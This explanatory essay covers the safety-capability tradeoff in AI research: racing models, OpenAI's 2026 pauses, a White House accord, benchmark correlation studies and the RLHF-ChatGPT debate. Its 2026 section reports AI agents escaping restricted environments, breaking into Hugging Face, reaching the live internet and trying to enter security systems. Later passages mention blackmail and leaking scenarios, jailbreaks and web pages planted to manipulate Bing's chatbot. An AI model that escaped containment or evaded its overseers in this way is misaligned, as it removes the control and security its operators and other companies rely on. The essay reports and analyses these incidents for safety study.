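Gan presents his figures as an illustrative scenario, and none of the main inputs is estimated from data. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the number of companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In the same example, the risk is 40 percent if the government caps how much risk each company may cause, and Gan uses that figure to set how quickly safety research reduces the hazard. The size of the prize and the 50 percent research share are his own assumptions.

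He then sets the strength of the contest so that racing companies will choose the 50 percent research share, which largely explains why the contest looks so powerful. At that share, a month of delay is worth 8.3 percent. Discounting and the hazard externality together account for only 0.75 percent, so the contest has to account for the rest. That remainder also includes anything else that makes companies hurry, such as an executive's possible belief that the danger is small or that a rival would be less careful.

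If the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, companies won't choose 50 percent, however strong the contest is. The same total danger is then spread over fewer months, so lingering at each level adds more danger. With a nine-month takeoff, a company whose rivals stayed at 50 percent would do better either to slow almost to a stop or to race at the maximum of 95 percent. If Gan instead keeps the contest at its original strength, companies race at the maximum.

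The 69-month figure is particularly uncertain because it depends on rapid growth in compute. Companies that put 0.06 percent of their compute into capability research can finish in under six years only if their compute keeps doubling every six months, which makes it nearly 3,000 times as large by the end. Gan assumes this growth, but companies that rarely released a better product might not keep buying chips at that rate. He also assumes that each company keeps the same research share throughout and that the danger ends with the takeoff. If the rule may delay arrival by at most 12 months, the best takeoff lasts 30 months and the probability of catastrophe is 47 percent. That is still a large reduction, and a 12-month delay is much easier to imagine than one of more than four years.

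### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their closed environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its unreleased model Astra, and that it would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required this.

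OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) details the slowdown. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It wrote that the stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the inference compute of the work it covered. The large run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

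A second pause followed in September, when OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found unknown software flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October.

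OpenAI did incur a time-to-deployment tax, though its size is unclear. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra was "delayed a certain number of weeks", first by the pause after the Hugging Face break-in and then by extra work to make the launch safe. Some of that time went into alignment, including training Astra to respect security restrictions. In a test modelled on the break-in, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into the surrounding security systems in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI credits several long-running projects for Astra's better behaviour, so the extra weeks can't explain all of the improvement. Some of the delay also went into isolating computers and networks, which makes AI development safer without aligning a model.

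Even a developer that cared only about profit would have had to respond after its software broke into another company, to keep its customers and avoid lawsuits. By October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Companies have some self-interested reason to prevent accidents of this size, but not a catastrophe that would leave nobody to sue them.

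The pauses changed OpenAI's timetable but not what its rivals could gain from speed. Days before the August announcement, Anthropic had said its own safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that the two companies might now release models at different times while both prepared to go public. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that how long such efforts last would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally. He also thought more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. If so, slowing down had a private benefit that Gan's model leaves out.

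In that model, one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three companies cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent of its compute, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That reduction is about a quarter of what the same cut would achieve if all three made it. OpenAI's restraint was far milder. Its two pauses lasted 25 days in total, and it continued smaller training runs during the first.

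### The letter and the White House Accord

By August 2026, all the leading AI companies had signed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing means companies giving themselves "enough time", rather than a fixed delay, to meet reasonable safety standards, whether they choose to or have to. Signing a letter doesn't delay any product, so the letter is not evidence that any company has incurred an alignment tax.

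Gan argues that a voluntary promise to slow down wouldn't last, because each company could gain by speeding up again. This follows from his assumption that companies choose a speed once and keep it. Real companies can watch each other and respond, so a promise may hold if they all expect cheating to start a new race. This requires companies to be able to detect cheating. Gan cites work by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.

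On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, each company agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and keep them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work;
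- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary, although its text suggests that it may make sense to write these steps into law over time. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

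Companies will have to pay for the auditors and the internal teams, so the accord adds to what Leike called the development tax. It adds to the time-to-deployment tax only if a company holds back a model until the checks are complete, and none of the four layers requires this. The accord also doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI or penalise those that break its terms, so a company still gains as much as before by being a month earlier.

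The accord could still lower the risk if audits lead companies to do more safety work. When Gan raises every company's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of compute, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent, even though the companies respond by putting 75 percent of compute into capability research. He stresses that this is far above the 4 percent that a common rule would achieve with the same safety share. But the 21-point fall is slightly larger than the fall when one company almost stops its capability research. The accord doesn't set a safety share, however, and it doesn't require companies to publish the audits, so customers may be unable to favour the safer companies.

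Making the four layers compulsory would leave the reward for speed in place. One alternative in Gan's model is a common limit on capability research, which would need reliable inspection and might conflict with competition law. Another is for every company to publish its capability findings immediately, so that nobody can get ahead. But published findings would also reach foreign rivals, and a company that withheld a few would regain its advantage. A charge on capability work would change the incentive more directly by making each company pay for some of the danger its speed adds for others.

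## How to tell safety research from capability research

A charge or limit on capability research works only if somebody can tell which research it applies to. The same training method can make a model both safer and more capable, and a company that wants to look responsible has a reason to emphasize the safety gains. Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed that researchers who say they have made a model safer should also measure and report how their method affected its general capabilities.

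### Progress along a trend line and above it

Suppose model B does better than model A on a measure of safety and equally well on general capabilities, while model C does better than A on both. C's gain in general capabilities is the capabilities externality. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider C's overall effect on safety less clear than B's, since greater capability can make a model more dangerous.

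Their main example concerns image classifiers, programs that name what a picture shows. They measure general capability by accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and safety by *anomaly detection*, or how well a classifier detects pictures unlike those in its training data. The usual score for this, the AUROC, is the probability that the classifier gives a random anomalous picture a higher anomaly score than a random ordinary one. Random guessing scores 50 percent and perfect detection scores 100 percent.

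More accurate classifiers also tend to detect anomalies better, so on a graph of the two scores they lie around a rising line. A developer can therefore improve anomaly detection just by building a more accurate classifier. Hendrycks and Mazeika count a method as differential progress only if it lifts a classifier above the line, making it safer than one would expect at its accuracy. Such methods have room to help, since the line reaches an anomaly detection AUROC of only about 88 percent even at perfect accuracy.

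If safety normally rises by b points for each point of capability, then

progress above the line = ΔS − b × ΔC,

where ΔS and ΔC are the changes in safety and capability. In this made-up example, b is 0.5.

| Change | Accuracy | AUROC | Progress above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| More training data | +4 | +2 | 0 |
| Better anomaly detector on the same classifier | 0 | +2 | 2 |
| New training method that helps with both | +4 | +5 | 3 |
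| Less accurate classifier | −4 | 0 | 2 |

The new training method makes the most progress above the line, but it has a capabilities externality of 4 points. Improving the balance between safety and capabilities is therefore a different goal from avoiding externalities. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that all safety researchers improve the balance, and that the more cautious ones also keep externalities to a minimum. The bottom row shows a weakness of the formula. A classifier that gets worse at its job and no better at detecting anomalies counts as progress, even though few developers would use it.

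### How to test a safety benchmark

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which Hendrycks co-wrote, extended this idea to language models. It examined which safety benchmarks a developer could improve on merely by building a more capable model, because such benchmarks make safetywashing easy.

They began with 12 capability benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the results of 26 chat models in a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark, and rescaled each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A standard technique called principal component analysis then finds the weights that spread the models' weighted totals as far apart as possible, on condition that the squares of the weights add up to 1. A model's total is its capability score:

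capability score of model i = Σⱼ wⱼBᵢⱼ,

where Bᵢⱼ is the model's rescaled result on benchmark j and wⱼ is the weight of that benchmark. If all 12 weights were equal, each would be 1/√12, or 0.29. A model one standard deviation above average on every benchmark would then score about 3.5. In the actual results, Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85 and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56. This one number accounted for 71 percent of the variation in the benchmark results, so a model that did well on one capability test usually did well on the others.

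Next, they ranked the models by capability score and by their results on each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which, if there are no ties, is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1.

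The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues therefore consider a safety benchmark barely distinct from a capability test if its correlation with capabilities is similar, and they call a correlation below 0.4 low.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on overseeing AI | 0.89 |
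| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in research on overseeing AI | 0.78 |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against other models | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Three jailbreak tests | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −0.28 to −0.43 |
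| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

By their count, about half of the safety benchmarks largely measured capability. Scores on these benchmarks correlated about as strongly with training compute as with capability (0.83 for TruthfulQA, for example), so a developer could raise them by spending more on training. More capable models did worse on some other benchmarks because, in this sample, they flattered users more and knew more about making weapons.

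Two benchmarks on the same subject can give opposite results. BBQ tests for social bias with two kinds of question. Scores have a correlation of −0.37 with general capability when the text leaves the answer open, and 0.77 when the text contains the answer, because the model then mostly needs to read well. BBQ includes these easier questions as a comparison, but Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind used results on them as a measure of safety.

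The choice of formula matters too. A model is well calibrated if, for instance, it is right 70 percent of the time when it says it is 70 percent sure. One common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. For a model that always has the same confidence c and is right with probability p, a simple version is

Brier score = (p − c)² + p(1 − p).

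Only the first term of the Brier score measures calibration. A model that is always 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0 + 0.24. A model that is always 95 percent confident and right 90 percent of the time is slightly overconfident, yet its score is much lower, and therefore better, at 0.0025 + 0.09. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure based only on the calibration term had a correlation of 0.20. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend the calibration-only measure.

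They also ask the creators of new safety benchmarks to report how their benchmarks correlate with capability, to design benchmarks that correlate less with it, and to recheck old ones as training methods change. Developers should claim to have improved safety only if they have made differential progress. Safety researchers should work on problems that will remain when models get larger and leave the rest to general progress in AI.

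### What a correlation can't show

These correlations compare different models, but classifying a piece of research requires knowing how it changes a single model. Even if capable models do better on TruthfulQA, a particular training method might raise a model's TruthfulQA score without affecting its mathematical ability. Ren and colleagues agree that comparing methods on the same model would help, but they doubt that researchers will keep doing this once a benchmark becomes popular. That is a good reason to distrust a company's comparison of its new model with its old one, but not to dismiss an experiment that measures both safety and general ability before and after training. In the gradient projection experiment, for example, a Qwen model's safety average rose by 27 points and its general ability fell by about 1, which is clear differential progress even if safety and capability are correlated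 across other models.

A correlation between capability and safety may also arise because companies that can afford the largest models can also afford the most safety training, which could make capability appear to improve safety by itself. But in base models, which haven't had this training, Ren and colleagues still found a correlation with capability of 0.70 for TruthfulQA and −0.66 for sycophancy. Differences in safety training therefore don't explain most of the pattern on these two benchmarks.

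Their advice to leave correlated problems to the general advance of AI is harder to defend, because a high correlation shows that safety improves with capability, but not that it improves enough. Suppose each new model gives dangerous medical advice half as often as the one before, but ten times as many people use it. Capability and safety are perfectly correlated, yet five times as many people get dangerous advice. In the ImageNet example, too, anomaly detection would still be far from perfect even if accuracy reached 100%.

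A low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A benchmark that scored models at random would have a correlation of about zero. With only 26 models, the correlation for a benchmark unrelated to capability would have a standard error of 1/√25, or 0.2, so a result of 0.3 or −0.3 could easily be due to chance. The uncertainty is probably larger because several of the models belong to the same family.

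### Newer measurements with other models

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, show how much such results can depend on the sample of models. They tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on benchmarks for AI agents. In one of these, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and judges whether it was unsafe. The share of harmless records that models judged correctly had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU scores across the first nine models tested, but 0.16 across 20 models.

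The scoring rule made a similar difference. Wang and colleagues also scored the same 20 models on *balanced accuracy*, the average of their accuracy on harmless records and on unsafe ones. Balanced accuracy had a 0.71 correlation with MMLU, so R-Judge is a capability test by that score but not by its official one. The official score can also be misleading. A program that always answers "unsafe" gets 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models that gave usable answers, even though all five could partly distinguish harmless records from unsafe ones.

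A model can also score as safe because it is incompetent. AgentHarm gives an agent harmful tasks and measures how much of each task it completes. The safest of 18 models by this measure was Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest. It may have refused more often, or it may have failed at tasks that stronger models could do. If failure explains many of the good scores, a negative correlation between safety scores and capability doesn't show that more capable models are more willing to cause harm.

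Other tests avoid some of this difficulty by looking at what models choose to do. Wang and colleagues gave models fictional scenarios in which the models could blackmail somebody or leak information. Across 21 models, those with better scores on MMLU and GPQA tended to behave worse (a correlation of −0.44). *PropensityBench* (2025) found almost no relation between general capability and avoiding dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity (a correlation of about 0.10). Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, behaved more safely than most models that ranked above it in capability. *PropensityBench* measured capability by users' votes on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), which Ren and colleagues had examined as an alignment benchmark.

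Safety may be several different properties, even after accounting for capability. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reanalysed Ren and colleagues' data on benchmarks that don't simply track capability. Apart from the three jailbreak tests, many of these benchmarks correlated very weakly with one another. A method can therefore make a model more resistant to jailbreaks than its capability would predict without making it less sycophantic. Correlations across models can help identify suspect benchmarks, but they need to be recalculated with current models, and they can't replace testing models before and after each method is applied.

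### Whether capability includes commercial value

Hendrycks and Christiano disagreed about what should count as capability in such tests. Christiano pointed out that any research that makes AI systems more robust in practice also makes AI products more valuable, so it has a capabilities externality if "capability" means commercial value. He thought the same about honesty, since confident false statements keep companies from using AI in many applications.

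Hendrycks replied that he meant only general capabilities. Suppose a self-driving car handles snow badly. Fixing this could open up a large market for the car, but it wouldn't help a language model write programs. The fix has little or no externality by Hendrycks's definition, but a large one if commercial value counts.

Measures of robustness differ in how closely they correlate with general capability. Training an image classifier to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to a picture usually makes it less accurate on ordinary pictures. Among 63 classifiers trained this way, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of −0.42 between resistance and ordinary accuracy. But accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that classifiers often mislabel, had a correlation of 0.98 with ordinary accuracy, so a researcher who improves results on it will probably make classifiers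 better in general.

For honesty, Hendrycks used a distinction that he and Mazeika had drawn between three parts of truthfulness. Accuracy means having correct beliefs, calibration means having the right degree of confidence, and honesty means reporting what one believes. If a model has worked out that a bridge is unsafe but tells the engineer otherwise, making it honest doesn't require it to learn more about bridges, though making it accurate might. Hendrycks therefore treated accuracy as a capability goal and both calibration and honesty as safety goals.

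This distinction is useful, but safety and capabilities still overlap. Hendrycks's own list of general capabilities includes helpfulness, informativeness and carrying out clear instructions. An honest model is more informative than one that conceals what it knows, and it would also be a better assistant in AI research. Researchers again need to measure whether a particular honesty method has an externality.

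Hendrycks accepted that people are more likely to use AI systems that seem safe, which could speed up AI development. He thought this effect was very small compared with that of direct capability research. He also warned that the same objection to safety research would apply even to talking about the dangers of AI, because that might attract investors.

He gave no measurement of the effect, but a rough calculation suggests its size. Suppose a safety method makes a product popular enough for its developer to buy 5 percent more computing power. If computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, the method brings the developer's progress forward by 6 × log₂(1.05) = 0.42 months, or about 13 days. That is small for one method, but 20 such gains in a row would add up to more than eight months.

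Hendrycks's definition is better for choosing between research projects. If commercial value counts as an externality, almost every safety method that anyone would want to use has one, so the term no longer helps distinguish between projects. Commercial effects still matter for estimating how much safety research as a whole speeds up AI.

Even by the narrower definition, research can move from one category to the other. Hendrycks said that if robustness research became the best way to improve accuracy on ImageNet, capability researchers would take it up, and safety researchers should then work on something else. Something like this may have happened with ANLI, a test made of sentences that had fooled earlier language models. Ren and colleagues think it may once have measured a distinct weakness, but its correlation with capability is now 0.82.

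### When a better model is good and bad news

People who worry about the alignment tax and people who worry about capabilities externalities can disagree about the same successful experiment.

| What a safety method does to general performance | By the alignment tax standard | By the externality standard |
|---|---|---|
| Raises it | Good: developers want to use the method | Bad: the method also speeds up AI development |
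| Leaves it unchanged | Good: developers lose no performance | Good: no direct effect on the pace |
| Lowers it | Bad: developers may refuse to use the method | Good: no direct effect on the pace |

OpenAI's experiment with process supervision is a real example. The researchers welcomed its negative alignment tax, but Ren and colleagues complain that researchers increasingly use "scalable oversight", a term for supervising AI systems whose work people can't fully check, to describe step-by-step feedback that improves results in mathematics.

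A method that leaves general performance unchanged meets both standards, and Hendrycks and Mazeika favour research of this kind. They also want researchers to shrink the loss in capabilities that safety features cause, so they don't regard a high alignment tax as a sign of good safety research.

When a safety method raises performance, it matters whether developers can get the gain without the safety benefit. They can't easily do so with process supervision, because the better results come from rewarding reasoning that people endorse. Wide adoption would therefore spread the safety benefit along with the capability. But anyone could use Mou and colleagues' mixture of refusals and general examples without the refusals. A separable gain like this is the worse kind of externality because it does nothing to encourage safety.

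The loss is also smaller if capability researchers would soon have found the same method, because safety researchers have then brought the gain forward by only a few months.

### Safety research that leads to earlier release

A safety method can increase danger without making a model any more capable, if it persuades a developer to release a model that would otherwise have stayed in the laboratory. Ignoring accidents before release, the total risk is

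probability of release × probability of catastrophe if released.

Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if released, and its developer is 30 percent likely to release it. The total risk is 6 percent. Safety research then reduces the chance of catastrophe after release to 8 percent, which reassures the developer and makes release 90 percent likely. The total risk rises to 7.2 percent, even though the model is safer.

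Research that reduces a model's risk may lead to a release that society would be better off without, even if the developer judges the danger correctly. A company that bears only part of the harm will accept more risk than is good for everybody, so it may release the model once the risk falls just below its own limit. Wrong estimates make this problem worse. If research removes the small, visible failures that customers complain about but leaves a rare and disastrous one, the model will look safer than it is.

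Safety work helped to end OpenAI's pause in September 2026, because the company resumed training after fixing the weaknesses its agents had found. This doesn't show that the work increased the danger. Without it, OpenAI might have waited longer, or commercial pressure might have led it to resume with the weaknesses still there.

The argument depends on safety research changing the developer's decision to release the model. If the developer in the example would have released it anyway, the same research lowers the risk from 20 to 8 percent. The argument is also weaker if failures come in all sizes, because then each improvement prevents some harm and the small failures that remain serve as warnings of larger ones. Companies have their own reasons to fix failures that put customers off, so an outside researcher who works on them changes little in either direction. Research that reveals hidden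 dangers should make an early release less likely.

Hendrycks and Mazeika consider a false sense of security a real danger and want AI researchers to guard against it, as people do in other industries, rather than give up safety research. That seems right for the field as a whole, although the effect on release could still be a reason to prefer research on testing to research on making products look better behaved.

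### Alignment methods in the wrong hands

Aligning a system can also make it more useful to people with harmful aims. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that somebody who wants to use a very powerful AI to seize control of a country needs it to follow instructions reliably. If it pursues its own goals, the plan will probably fail. Methods that make AI do what its operator wants may therefore lower the risk of an AI takeover while raising the risk of a takeover by people using AI.

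Some methods that researchers use can make a model either safer or more harmful. RLHF can train a model to be harmless, but anyone with enough access can use it to train a harmful one. In *representation engineering*, an operator changes a model's internal activity to make it, for example, more honest or less inclined to seek power, and the same technique can do the reverse. It requires access to the model's internal workings, which its designers have, as does anyone who downloads a model with public weights.

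Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion speculative, and some considerations count against it. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests helps prevent misuse by ordinary users, though it works less well against the people who control the training. An AI that served everyone's interests would also, at least in principle, protect every group. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think limiting competition between developers and requiring outside risk assessments could reduce both risks.

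*Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) describes how governments and companies already use alignment methods to control information. China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Chinese chatbots such as DeepSeek decline to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. The refusal training is technically the same as that used by other developers to block requests for bomb-making instructions.

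Censoring a chatbot doesn't make it better at reasoning, so such misuse isn't a capabilities externality. A refusal method could pass every test that Ren and colleagues propose and still be useful to a censor. Robustness research may have the same problem. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see no equally direct path from robustness to misuse, but a chatbot that withstands every trick for bypassing its restrictions also withstands those people use to get around censorship. Ball and Hackemann call for competition between models, better audits of what developers have aligned them to do, and more thought about misuse before researchers publish, rather than an end to alignment research.

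### Defining safety research by its aim

All these tests judge research by its effects. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, instead count a research project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. This definition includes work on biased hiring programs and privacy breaches as well as human extinction. They argue that a field's boundaries influence who gets funding and whom governments consult, so a narrower definition would leave out people whose research could reduce harm.

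Ren and colleagues want to count research as safety research only if measurements can separate its goal from general capability progress. Their definition often gives the same result as Harding and Kirk-Giannini's. Most of the bias benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied had low correlations with capability, so research on bias can count as safety research under both definitions. The results differ for a project that makes self-driving cars recognise pedestrians more accurately by improving computer vision in general. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would include it because it aims to prevent deaths, while Ren and colleagues would regard it as capability research.

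Researchers can claim a safety aim much more easily than a safety effect. Ren and colleagues describe researchers who present capability work as safety work to win grants, and papers that count as safety research mainly because a well-known safety team wrote them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition doesn't prevent this by itself, since a funder still has to find out whether the stated aim is sincere and whether the project is likely to achieve it.

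But their definition lets a project belong to more than one field, so the pedestrian project can be both safety research and capability research. A funder who cares most about road deaths could reasonably support it. One who worries about the pace of AI development could accept that it is safety research and still prefer a project that reduces crashes without improving computer vision in general.

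## Whether RLHF and interpretability sped up AI development

RLHF is the most disputed example of safety research that advanced capabilities. Researchers who worried about AI escaping human control developed it for language models, and it then helped turn those models into products that millions of people wanted. Critics make a similar charge, with less evidence, against *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Whether either charge is right depends on how AI would have developed without the safety researchers. Nobody can observe that, so every estimate rests partly on guesses.

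### Why safety researchers worked on RLHF

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defends his work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people judge its actions by their likely consequences and train it to choose actions they would rate highly. He didn't expect this to be enough, because people can misjudge consequences and a system might behave well only until it was strong enough to overpower its overseers. But the remedies that interested him, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also required learning from expensive human judgements. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought such learning was impractical, so they took little interest in its deeper problems. He wanted to show that it worked and then move on to those problems.

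Christiano first considered using a program to simulate human feedback. Dario Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that a demonstration with real people would be more convincing. In the 2017 experiment, people compared pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and the system learned from feedback on less than 1 percent of its behaviour. A trial with language models that year looked unpromising. Geoffrey Irving then led a larger team that got RLHF working on language models in 2019. Christiano took over when Irving left for DeepMind, and the team improved the method until it seemed ready for products. Ryan Lowe led the work of applying it, which produced InstructGPT. People preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the much larger GPT-3.

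Christiano later conceded that he had expected methods such as debate to start working on models the size of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, and had been wrong by a factor of about 100. Safety researchers could therefore have left RLHF to others and spent those years on methods suited to small models. He considered this the best argument that the early work had achieved little.

### From InstructGPT to ChatGPT

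OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. The team behind it had modest expectations and didn't want to present it as a fundamental advance. According to Techyes' *Chatgpt openai history two year anniversary* (2024), they debated whether to build a narrower tool for meetings, writing or coding, and co-founder John Schulman argued for keeping it broad. Some people wanted to wait, since GPT-4 was already in development. They also had in mind that Meta had just withdrawn its Galactica model after it generated false research.

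MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) cites estimates that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in January, two months after its release. By then, Microsoft was building OpenAI's technology into Office and Bing under a $10 billion deal.

Hendrycks blamed safety researchers for some of the acceleration in AI development. He wrote that an alignment team's work on InstructGPT had been instrumental in making ChatGPT arrive "far earlier than it would have otherwise". In his view, ChatGPT's arrival made Google far more competitive in AI and drew many billions of dollars into efforts to build AGI. Whether he is right depends on how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success, how soon someone else would have used it, and how much faster AI has advanced because of ChatGPT.

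### How much ChatGPT owed to RLHF

A commenter on Christiano's post argued that RLHF was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which had attracted much less attention. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also become considerably more capable since GPT-3. He gave more weight to how OpenAI presented ChatGPT, as a conversational assistant that anyone could use for free. OpenAI had offered its earlier models mainly to software developers. Many people were discovering years of progress all at once. He thought a model trained to imitate good conversations, with no reinforcement learning, would have had much the same effect.

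Some evidence comes from comparing two models that OpenAI sold to developers. It trained text-davinci-002 by imitation and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. The comparisons Christiano had seen suggested that the second model was a real but modest improvement. But such comparisons mostly measure the average quality of answers to ordinary requests. A company that releases a chatbot to the public also cares about its worst answers, as Galactica's withdrawal shows, and RLHF may help more with those.

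The commenter's best example was Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to Bing in February 2023. It was so aggressive towards some users that the commenter called it economically unviable. Another reader had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. If so, Sydney gives some idea of what ChatGPT might have been like with imitation training alone. But Sydney could also search the web, and users planted web pages to manipulate it. It also often repeated itself, which text-davinci-002 didn't, so Microsoft may just have trained it badly.

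The commenter credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. That estimate seems high if it refers to the quality of the answers, but defensible if OpenAI would not have risked releasing a less predictable chatbot so widely.

RLHF didn't make ChatGPT's release inevitable. In his exchange with Hendrycks, Christiano pointed out that Anthropic had trained a very similar chatbot long before and used it for research with almost no publicity, although it believed demonstrations would help it raise money. He therefore thought critics should object to companies that generate hype for their own advantage, rather than to safety research that makes products more viable. The distinction is fair, but it offers limited comfort to researchers who can't control what their employers release. Christiano had left OpenAI almost two years before ChatGPT came out.

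### How soon others would have used RLHF

Researchers had trained software agents with human feedback since at least 2008, so the basic idea didn't depend on OpenAI's safety team. But the commenter doubted that others would soon have applied it to large language models. He wrote that in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, the only other capabilities-focused laboratory to do so was Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI. The gap was actually almost two and a half years, which strengthens his argument. DeepMind published results from Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in September 2022, but Irving had helped to lead that project, so it isn't an independent case either.

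Christiano said he had never doubted that somebody would use RLHF once it mattered commercially. He thought Schulman's team had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success. The commenter replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have held off if somebody had argued forcefully against RLHF. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

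Another commenter argued that safety researchers' work on RLHF either made no difference, because others would have developed it anyway, or did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano answered that most research matters by making things happen sooner and in a different way. He said that an earlier start on RLHF gives safety researchers more time for the problems that come after it, and that this benefit has to be weighed against the harm.

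The balance probably changed over time. In 2018, RLHF had little commercial use, so an extra year of experience with it added very little to capability progress. By 2022, it could help launch a product. The case for the early experiments is therefore stronger than the case for refining the method until it was ready for customers. But the early experiments made the later product possible, and Christiano's miscalculation reduces what safety researchers gained from the head start.

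### From $10 billion to a number of weeks

The commenter estimated that ChatGPT affected AI development as much as about $10 billion of additional investment in capability research would have. He was thinking mostly of Google's internal spending and investment elsewhere in the industry, which are separate from Microsoft's $10 billion deal with OpenAI.

When Christiano challenged the figure, the commenter checked whether it was plausible. He guessed that AI investment in 2023 totaled $200 billion to $500 billion, and that market conditions and new products could change a year's total by about half, or $100 billion to $250 billion. He attributed half of that variation, $50 billion to $125 billion, to products. ChatGPT's $10 billion would then be 8 to 20 percent of the products' share, which he thought reasonable for by far the biggest AI product in years.

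Christiano had objected that if every important event got this much credit, the effects would add up to far more than the actual variation in investment. He later pointed out that this objection is flawed because the effects of independent causes partly cancel, and their variances add up. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². The existence of many other causes therefore neither rules out nor confirms the commenter's figure.

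Ten billion dollars is 2 to 5 percent of the guessed total. Christiano was willing to accept an increase of that size, which he guessed might bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only one year.

His other guesses allow a rough check. In the exchange with Hendrycks, he estimated that 10 percent more people doing capability research would speed up progress by perhaps 3 percent, because they would partly get in each other's way and also need computing power. If money works similarly, 2 to 5 percent more investment would speed up progress by 0.6 to 1.5 percent, saving 0.3 to 0.8 weeks over one year. This agrees with his estimate of less than a week. Saving one to two weeks would take several years of extra investment, unless the increase is near the top of the range.

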